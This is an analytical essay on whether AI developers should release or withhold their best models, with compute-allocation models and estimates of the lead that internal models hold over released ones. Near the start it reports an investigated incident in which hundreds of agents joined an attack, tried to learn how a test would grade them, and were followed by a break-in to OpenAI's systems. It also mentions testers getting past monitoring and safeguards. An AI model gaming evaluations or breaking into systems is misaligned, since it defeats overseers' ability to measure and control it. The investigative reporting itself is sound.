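The incident is weaker evidence that releasing the model would have helped. The bad behaviour developed in training and became serious in tests with reduced safeguards. Customers would have used a more restricted version, mostly for ordinary work, so they might have seen nothing unusual.

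### Danger before release

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that developers and regulators focused too much on the moment of release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with cars and toys, which companies test before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful model can harm people who never buy it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody gave it, and any of this could happen while the model was still in training or used only by staff.

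METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's dangerous abilities before training it, and to test for them before staff use it widely. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came at roughly that stage. METR also wants better security and monitoring inside companies, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The Hugging Face incident fits this argument closely, because a rule that applied only when OpenAI put a model on sale would have taken effect too late, or never, for a model that OpenAI did not plan to sell.

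METR still argued that the public has a right to know about risks that companies impose on it, and that people can protect themselves better when they know what AI can do. People who know that a model can produce convincing fake photographs, for instance, can be suitably suspicious of photographs. A developer could provide that sort of information without offering the model to anyone.

Releasing a model can also cause the harms it reveals. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent outsiders from using a model to commit cybercrime or learn about weapons of mass destruction. AI Frontiers also sees a benefit in delaying release, because security companies can use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have access to the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed this approach.

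The attorneys general also objected on moral grounds, refusing to let companies use their residents as "guinea pigs" for new products. OpenAI learned a great deal from the GPT-4o update in a few days, but only by giving bad advice to people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Releasing a faulty model is a poor way to find its flaws if the company can get the same information from inspectors or paid testers.

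### Many users and a few inspectors

Inspectors can see things that customers don't learn from using Claude, such as how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found ways past safeguards after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them versions that were not public.

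Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. With this access, the investigators could establish things that ordinary use of the models could not have shown. They concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would grade them, since they already had a way to produce the answers.

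However, OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators could not examine the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators said they had disclosed any removal of information important to their conclusions.

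METR took no payment for the work, but it disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. ChatGPT users don't have this worry and can publish whatever they like. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could do some of this continuously.

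Even with unlimited access, a few inspectors would struggle to find rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million. Ten inspectors who each hold 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it happens about 500 times in the first week. A million automated conversations would give the inspectors a 63% chance of seeing the fault, but only if their tests resemble what real users do. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o update that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so it might not have thought to test for that.

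Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would fall somewhere in between. At 1,000 conversations each, they would hold ten million and could expect to meet the same fault about ten times. They could publish their findings and would know better than most users what to look for, but they would probably still miss some faults that appear only when a lonely or distressed person talks to the model for weeks. They would also learn little about how the developer's own staff and agents were using the model unless the developer told them.

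## Why a developer sells its best model or keeps it

A developer that has trained a new model can sell access to it, sell products built with it, such as a coding tool or a legal assistant, or use it for research on its successors. It can do all three at once with the same model, as Anthropic does with Claude. But each use needs computing capacity, or compute, and compute that is serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. The developer must therefore decide how to divide its compute, and also which models outsiders may use. These are separate decisions, since a developer could devote most of its compute to research and still sell its best model to everyone, or use most of its compute to serve customers with an old model while its own researchers have a much better one.

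Outsiders' leverage depends on both decisions. If a developer sells only finished products, for instance, users can still cancel, but other companies can no longer build on the model.

### Dividing 100 units of compute

A small calculation helps to explain how the value of research affects sales. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. If it uses x units to serve customers, it earns 10√x. It uses the other 100 − x units for research, which is worth b√(100 − x). The number b measures how productive research is, and would rise if a new model sped up the developer's experiments. Both amounts are in the same currency, and the value of research includes what the developer expects to earn later from better models.

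The square roots represent diminishing returns. The developer serves the best-paying customers and runs the most promising experiments first, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The first 25 units of sales earn 50, but the next 25 earn only 20.7.

The developer chooses x to maximize 10√x + b√(100 − x). At the best split, the last unit of compute is worth the same in either use, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving it. So 5/√x = b/(2√(100 − x)), which gives x = 10,000/(100 + b²).

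With b = 10, the developer sells 50 units and earns 70.7. If research becomes twice as productive, so that b = 20, it sells only 20 units and earns 44.7. Customer demand is unchanged, but the developer now has a better use for its machines.

Customers also lose leverage, because the developer can use the compute that served them for research if they leave. If they all left and the developer moved all its compute to research, its total would fall from 141.4 to 100 with b = 10, a loss of 29%, and from 223.6 to 200 with b = 20, a loss of 11%. In the earlier example of a large customer threatening to leave, the developer lost the whole payment because it had no other use for the capacity.

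However, research brings in money later, if at all, while suppliers must be paid now. Suppose the developer's compute bill is 60. With b = 10, its revenue covers the bill. With b = 20, its preferred split would leave it 15.3 short. Without outside capital, it needs 10√x to be at least 60, so it must sell at least 36 units. Its total is then 220, only slightly less than before, but its customers matter much more, because it couldn't pay the bill if it sold one unit less. Investors could remove this constraint by covering the 15.3.

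### Selling an older model

The calculation leaves out much, most importantly that a developer can sell an older model while withholding its best one. Customers would then keep some leverage through the revenue they provide.

Suppose x units of compute earn only 8√x when the developer uses them to sell the older model. The developer can still use its best model for research, so b stays the same. It chooses the best split of its compute for whichever model it sells. The last column below gives the total value it loses by withholding its best model.

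| Case | Revenue from selling the best model | Revenue from selling only the older model | Loss from withholding the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10, no bill to meet | 70.7 | 50.0 | 13.4 |
| b = 20, no bill to meet | 44.7 | 29.7 | 8.2 |
| b = 20, bill of 60, no outside capital | 60.0 | 60.0 | 27.7 |

When research becomes more valuable, the developer loses less by withholding its best model, because sales are a smaller part of what it cares about. The bill has the opposite effect, because earning 60 takes about 56 units of compute with the older model and 36 with the best one, so selling the older model leaves much less compute for research. A developer that is short of cash therefore has a strong reason to sell its best model, even if it mainly wants to do research.

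A developer would accept these losses only if withholding its best model had benefits, such as less work or more secrecy. If those benefits were worth 10, it would keep the model to itself in the second case and sell it in the other two.

The calculation also fixes compute at 100, though revenue can pay for more machines. It leaves out what a developer learns from its users and assumes the developer cares only about money.

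### How Anthropic actually divides its compute

In a letter to its investors about the third quarter of 2026, the hedge fund Situational Awareness estimated that about a third of the world's Claude usage is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. It also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites the letter in an essay that AdamYedidia (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh on public model release*.

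If Anthropic's share of Claude usage rose from 10% to a third, it would go from using Claude once for every nine customer uses to once for every two. The ratio of its own use to its customers' use would rise at least 4.5-fold.

These estimates come from an investor with a stake in the subject. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is betting on Anthropic and that, according to his letter of 24 November, the fund lost 65% in the third quarter. Aschenbrenner would benefit if other investors came to believe that Anthropic was using Claude to pull ahead.

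Anthropic's S-1 filing supports the 70% figure fairly well. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers would be 27% of that bill. His $9.7 billion for research is larger than the entire bill, so it probably includes other costs, such as salaries.

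Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry and drew on reporting by The Information. The customers' share of compute therefore seems to have fallen from about 40% in 2025 to under a third in early 2026, and the letter would put it below 30%. The sources don't all count the same way, so the decline is less certain than the fact that research gets most of the compute.

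Over the same period, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.5 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. For each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, it earned about $1.70 in 2025 and $6.80 in early 2026, if the two sets of accounts are comparable. A little over a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending supported nearly all of its revenue, so customers' share of compute is a poor measure of their leverage.

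That revenue currently more than covers the compute bill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and its revenue was $16.8 billion. But Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Anthropic would need 20 years to spend that much at the third quarter's rate, so its bills will probably rise steeply. It will then need much more revenue or outside capital to pay them.

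The estimate that a third of Claude usage is internal is harder to check, because these bills don't list Anthropic's own use separately. In September, Anthropic released some related numbers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute. For the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

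If all the compute that didn't serve customers went to research, that 12% would be about 9% of Anthropic's total, compared with 27% for customers. Claude's research work would then account for about a quarter of the compute that runs Claude. This falls between the letter's two estimates, which is plausible for July. But the check is rough, because AI-driven research may include compute for the experiments Claude starts as well as for running Claude. It also leaves out employees who use Claude for other work, such as sales.

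In an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the company would not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that made customers harder to serve. Anthropic allocates compute above that level case by case. It can move work among three kinds of chip and use its compute to develop models or speed up its own products, according to Sozai's page on the same interview, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*.

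Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that this took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and notes that a developer may not control the machines used for this and so may be unable to switch them to research.

A government could also try to change how a developer divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable. Under a policy to slow AI development, the company would use 20% for that and 51% to serve customers.

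### Patel's argument that release will stop paying

Anthropic spends most of its compute on research but still sells very capable models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) doubts that this will last. He argues that the downsides of releasing a leading developer's best model will grow sharply while the benefits shrink, so the developer will eventually stop releasing anything close to what it uses internally.

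One reason to keep a model internal is the tedious work a release requires. The developer has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for jobs its own researchers don't need. Anthropic can use Claude to improve AI even if Claude is bad at designing PowerPoint slides, but customers want a model that can design them well. This work takes effort away from research, and Patel thinks the resulting delay is good for humanity but bad for a company trying to win a race.

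He also thinks AI may begin to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If every new model then threatens another group of workers, releases could become very unpopular and provoke a strong reaction from the government. A developer might avoid this by improving its models without releasing them.

Patel thinks a developer can earn much more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling a bit more of its current models. He concludes from the letter's estimates that these companies' real business is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next, and that they serve users along the way. He predicts that they will eventually no longer need those users. He wants a rule requiring developers to release a model before using it to build a successor.

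Both halves of his argument can be applied to the 100-unit example. The work and unpopularity of a release make withholding more attractive, and a higher b reduces what the developer loses by withholding. A developer with b = 20 and plenty of money loses only 8.2 by withholding its best model, so it would do so if it would lose more than that from the research delay caused by a release.

Anthropic's S-1 filing gives Patel some support. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has a high b, whether or not the belief is correct.

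The cost side of the argument seems weaker to me than the benefit side.

If AI speeds up research, it should also speed up the writing of safeguards, interfaces and legal documents, so releasing a model may take less work. Secrecy also carries a political risk, because the public might react more angrily to a hidden model than to a released one. But Patel's argument can hold even if some burdens of release don't grow, because it depends only on the value of winning the race growing faster than the value of current sales. A developer that expects superintelligence within a few years may well believe that it will.

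His prediction also depends on when a developer can do without revenue from its users. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. If investors keep paying, a developer could do without that revenue before its research has earned anything.

### Keeping a model to build products

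A developer that wants money soon might also withhold its best model. Alex Kantrowitz argued this in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026). He thinks the right strategy depends on how far ahead a developer is.

If one or two developers have a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup, because customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. If several have similarly capable models, competition pushes down the price of access, and the best products make the most money. Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic were between these situations, with a narrow lead over Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers of open-weight models. He suggested that their best move might be to keep their top models to themselves and build products that competitors couldn't match with older models.

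Suppose a developer's best model would bring in an extra $20 million a month in access fees for as long as it stayed ahead of rivals' models. If the developer kept the model to itself, it could build a product that earned an extra $5 million a month for four years, or $240 million in total, because customers would arrange their work around the product and be slow to leave. With a six-month lead, access would bring in only $120 million, so the developer should keep the model. With a two-year lead, access would bring in $480 million, so it should sell. With no lead, rivals could build the same product, and the developer would gain nothing by withholding the model.

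Developers have already moved into their customers' markets. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Cursor, which was one of Anthropic's best customers and relied heavily on its models. Anthropic went on to release tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised services in those fields, fell after the announcement.

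Brookings connects developers' expansion into applications to the cost of data centres. If competing models become hard to tell apart, developers can't charge much more for access than it costs to provide, so they need income from applications to pay for the data centres. They then have a conflict of interest, because they compete with the companies they supply.

Developers' contracts let them restrict customers from using their services to compete with them. Anthropic bans customers from using its services to build competing products, which, read literally, could apply to a coding or legal application as well as a rival model. Google and OpenAI have narrower bans on using their services to develop competing models.

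A developer could get the same advantage less conspicuously by withholding a new model. Customers would not lose a service they already had, as Windsurf did, and they might not know how much better the withheld model was.

Brookings doubts that refusing to supply competitors would work well now, because an application company can switch to another developer. But it cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025. All three could withhold their best models to help their own applications. Application companies would then have to rely on open-weight models, such as GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu. Brookings considers GLM-5 similar to American models at coding and much cheaper.

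Kantrowitz called his own scenario unlikely, and neither company had adopted the strategy by December. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available in November, even though this let Cursor and other competitors of Claude Code build on it. If developers did adopt the strategy, buyers would keep some leverage, because subscribers could still complain about a product, as ChatGPT's did to get GPT-4o back. The companies that build on the models would lose the most leverage, and they are the customers best able to test a model and compare it with others.

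### Pressure to keep selling

Kantrowitz acknowledged that withholding the best models would probably destroy developers' revenue from API access, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months.

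A modest fall in sales could make Anthropic unprofitable. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion for the third quarter, a margin of 11%. If revenue fell by more than 11% and costs stayed the same, the company would make a loss. It has enough cash to survive losses for some time, but its new shareholders might not like them.

Selling an older model would avoid part of the loss, though perhaps not a large part. In the interview that Podcast Digest summarises, Rao said that even ordinary consumers switch at once when a new version of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, comes out. The digest also describes new generations as more capable and about three times cheaper to run. If so, a developer that sold only its older model would need more compute to do the same work for customers, leaving less for research. Rao has reason to stress the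 appeal of new models because his company earns its money from them, but the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue when it had to withdraw Fable 5 in June fits what he said.

By continuing to sell its best model, one developer can increase the loss that all the others face from withholding theirs. An older model may sell well while everyone else's models are equally old, but customers will leave if another developer releases something better. Suppose that, in the 100-unit example, a rival's release cuts the older model's earnings from 8√x to 4√x, while the developer's best model would still earn 10√x. With b = 20 and no bill to pay, the loss from withholding rises from 8.2 to 19.6.

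Open-weight models have a similar effect. Patience argues that they limit what developers can charge even without winning much of the market, because buyers can always point to the cheaper alternative. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. It runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, and Patience thinks it will be good enough for many buyers.

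Open-weight models make it harder to sell an old model at a high price. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If the same gap held for other skills, a developer whose products fell seven months behind its rivals' would be charging for capabilities that customers could get by downloading an open-weight model. It could still compete on reliability or convenience.

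But open-weight models can also encourage a developer to withhold its best model. They reduce what it can earn by selling access to any of its models, including the best one, which makes using that model for its own products and research more attractive by comparison. Kantrowitz's argument relies partly on this. Cheap alternatives leave customers with something to use, but they don't guarantee that anyone will sell the most capable models.

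Developers also have reasons that aren't financial. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea of hoarding in an interview the same week that Kantrowitz wrote. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". Journalists and employees could cite those words against him if OpenAI changed course. But a company can sincerely intend to share its technology and still keep a particular model for a long time. Altman didn't promise to release every model or set a deadline, and that month's break-in at Hugging Face mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

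### What rivals learn from a release

Competition also gives developers a reason to withhold their best models, because releasing them helps rivals catch up. One way rivals do this is distillation, in which a company sends a better model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude.

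The outputs are cheap compared with the research behind them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude. Even if all were output tokens at Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, they would cost $4 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in an hour.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has limits. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller Qwen models, the largest scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and the smallest scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Distilled models may also do well on particular tests but worse in general, and learning to reason usually takes a lot of trial and error that a developer can't copy from another model's answers.

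Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower match a given level of ability with several times less compute, but doubts that this makes up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. If distillation cut the compute needed to a quarter, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. The follower would still be behind, but the leader's lead would be worth much less.

A competitor that is behind can also use a released model for its own AI research. According to Brookings, xAI used Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer, to help train and test its own model until Anthropic blocked it in January 2026. Anthropic's sale of access to Cursor was therefore helping a competitor develop its model faster.

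Even the news of a release can help other researchers, because knowing that something is possible makes them more willing to spend time and money on it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

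Withholding a model stops rivals from distilling it or using it for research, but it does less to keep ideas secret. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and Epoch AI thinks that knowledge flows between companies in both directions. Even if a developer kept its best model internal for a year, a rival could still work out how to build a similar one.

The choice depends partly on the kind of rival a developer faces. A competitor with an equally good model has little to learn from a release, but it can take customers from a developer that sells only older models, so close competition favours release. A follower with much less compute has more to learn, so a developer that worries mainly about followers has more reason to withhold its best model. This complicates Kantrowitz's advice to sell when the lead is long and access is therefore valuable, because selling access helps followers shorten that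 lead.

If the leading developers all withheld their best models, open-weight developers would have only older models to distill and might fall further behind. The leaders could then sell their older models for longer before free ones caught up, and customers would lose some of the protection that open-weight models now give them.

A developer can sell its best model to a few companies that it trusts or can watch closely, rather than to everyone or no one. This brings in some revenue without giving an account to every competitor trying to catch up. Large-scale distillation requires many requests, which are easier to spot when the developer knows who its customers are.

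## How far internal models run ahead of released ones

Even a developer that means to sell every model it trains has each one to itself for a while. During that time its staff work with a better model than its customers do. How much better depends on how long customers wait and how fast the developer's models are improving:

internal-external gap = release delay × pace of progress

A capability index combines scores from many tests into one number, so it can measure how fast models improve. If a developer's best internal model improves by 1.25 points a month, and each model goes on sale three months after staff start using it, the best model on sale trails the best internal one by an average of 3.75 points.

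If the pace doubles to 2.5 points a month and the delay stays at three months, the gap doubles to 7.5 points. The developer is no more secretive than before, and it can truthfully tell customers that their wait has not grown. If the delay also doubles, to six months, the gap reaches 15 points, four times the original.

These are averages. The gap jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when the developer releases one, so it may be close to zero on launch day and large a month later. A developer can also close the gap without releasing the model that opened it. If staff get a model that is never released, but the developer sells an equally good one two months later, customers have waited two months for that level of ability.

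### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees in about fifteen sessions and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. The team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

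The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI publishes. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before the change and 29 after it. At the faster rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the past year as it had previously made in two.

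The confidence interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. When METR tried others, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

With models from all developers included, the estimate was only 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A simpler possibility is that some other developers had not sped up as much.

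Anthropic's August risk report suggested that the year's faster progress might have been a single jump, because new tools and new evaluation methods could have raised scores once without speeding up later progress. METR tested this by fitting two forecasts to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, one with a single jump and one with a lasting increase in pace, and comparing both with the scores of four later models. The forecast with a lasting increase missed by 1.9 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the single jump, and fitted better in 81% of statistical resamples. This favours sustained acceleration, though only four later models were tested.

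### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 新智元 adds that training compute grew more slowly after October 2025 than before. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that more researchers and more compute for running models accounted for much of the rest. It called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

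By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work. But according to Bot Mutiny, Claude could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

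Staff thought their own work had sped up by much more than a factor of two. In an informal survey and a poll on the company's internal chat, they estimated the speed-up at 1.3 to 1.4 times in spring 2025, about five times with Mythos 5 in June 2026, and about 12 times with an unreleased model called Model 4 in October.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a twelvefold speed-up for researchers could produce only a twofold speed-up in progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. They would have to improve three times as fast if they had supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times as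 fast if they had supplied two-thirds. She uses a range of two to three.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that output grows with the square root of each. If compute for experiments doesn't speed up, doubling the output requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed, which is close to what staff reported.

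She calls that figure very uncertain, and a chat poll is a weak check on it. But the calculation at least shows how employees can feel that AI has transformed their work while the index rises only twice as fast.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. 新智元 mentions a whole table predicting the scores of upcoming models.

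Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they would like, as METR concedes. Some risks to its independence are on record. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it was critical. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its split of compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

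The assessment still revealed information missing from Anthropic's public documents. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

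METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

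METR's review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's best models would have gained about nine points in that time, so an outsider who waited for an independent opinion of the July models was further behind than a customer who waited for the next release.

People who looked only at released models could easily have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He adds that an earlier Anthropic system card had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7, and that recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Even some experts at METR had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

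### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

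A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded much less cautious. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

Both statements could be true. He may have been referring to later work, or AI may have been offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would keep the index on its previous trend. For the period up to October, the report deserves more weight than the interview because it is based on measurements. The report also fits METR's finding that the acceleration looks smaller when all developers are included.

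OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The error in those predictions is called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI reported how well its models had predicted some of its own code, which they had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so one would expect a slowdown.

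Nobody has a reliable way to convert a change in how fast loss falls into a change in how fast models become more useful, so the sevenfold change applies only to loss, and only on one kind of text. The OpenAI figures add a second company and a measure that, unlike benchmarks, doesn't run out of difficult questions. Model 4 got more than half the answers right on each of the 15 tests behind its score, and leaving out three of them, which were faulty or contained some extremely hard questions, would raise that score by 1.1 points. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models have the same problem, and find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

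The comparison with past progress also depends on the baseline period. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes much of that faster period. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### From index points to months

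In *If it's not safe for the public* (24 November 2026), Jacob Brinton used a chart of Anthropic's internal and public models from METR's assessment to measure the gap between them. He compared the best internal score with the best public score on each day from late February 2026, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. The average gap was about five points. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

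The gap rises to 5.4 points if the calculation accounts for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. A withdrawal widens the gap even though the internal models have not changed. Suppose that over ten days the best internal model scores 170 and the best public one 165, an average gap of five points. If the developer withdraws the public model for two of those days, and the next best public model scores 161, the gap on those days is nine points and the average rises to 5.8.

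Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and, according to Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, restored it on 1 July. The withdrawal lasted about three weeks at most, out of seven months. To raise the average by 0.4 points, it must have widened the gap by roughly four points on the days it was in force. Brinton's figure of five is rounded, so the four is approximate, but it shows how much a government order can widen the gap in a short time.

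On its own version of the index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026, a gap it describes as similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By that comparison, the models available to Anthropic's staff were ahead of the public's by slightly more than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic calculates its scores separately, so the two scales may not match exactly.

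By early December the gap was somewhat larger than Brinton's average. Lifland (2026) noticed in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that a new Anthropic post mentioned an internal model with a score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. Dividing the gap by the pace of improvement converts it from points to months, and the table uses METR's slopes for that pace.

| Measurement | Gap in points | Months of progress at 29 points a year | Months of progress at 15 points a year |
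|---|---|---|---|
| Brinton's average, February to September 2026 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| The same, allowing for the withdrawal of Fable 5 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Early December 2026 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

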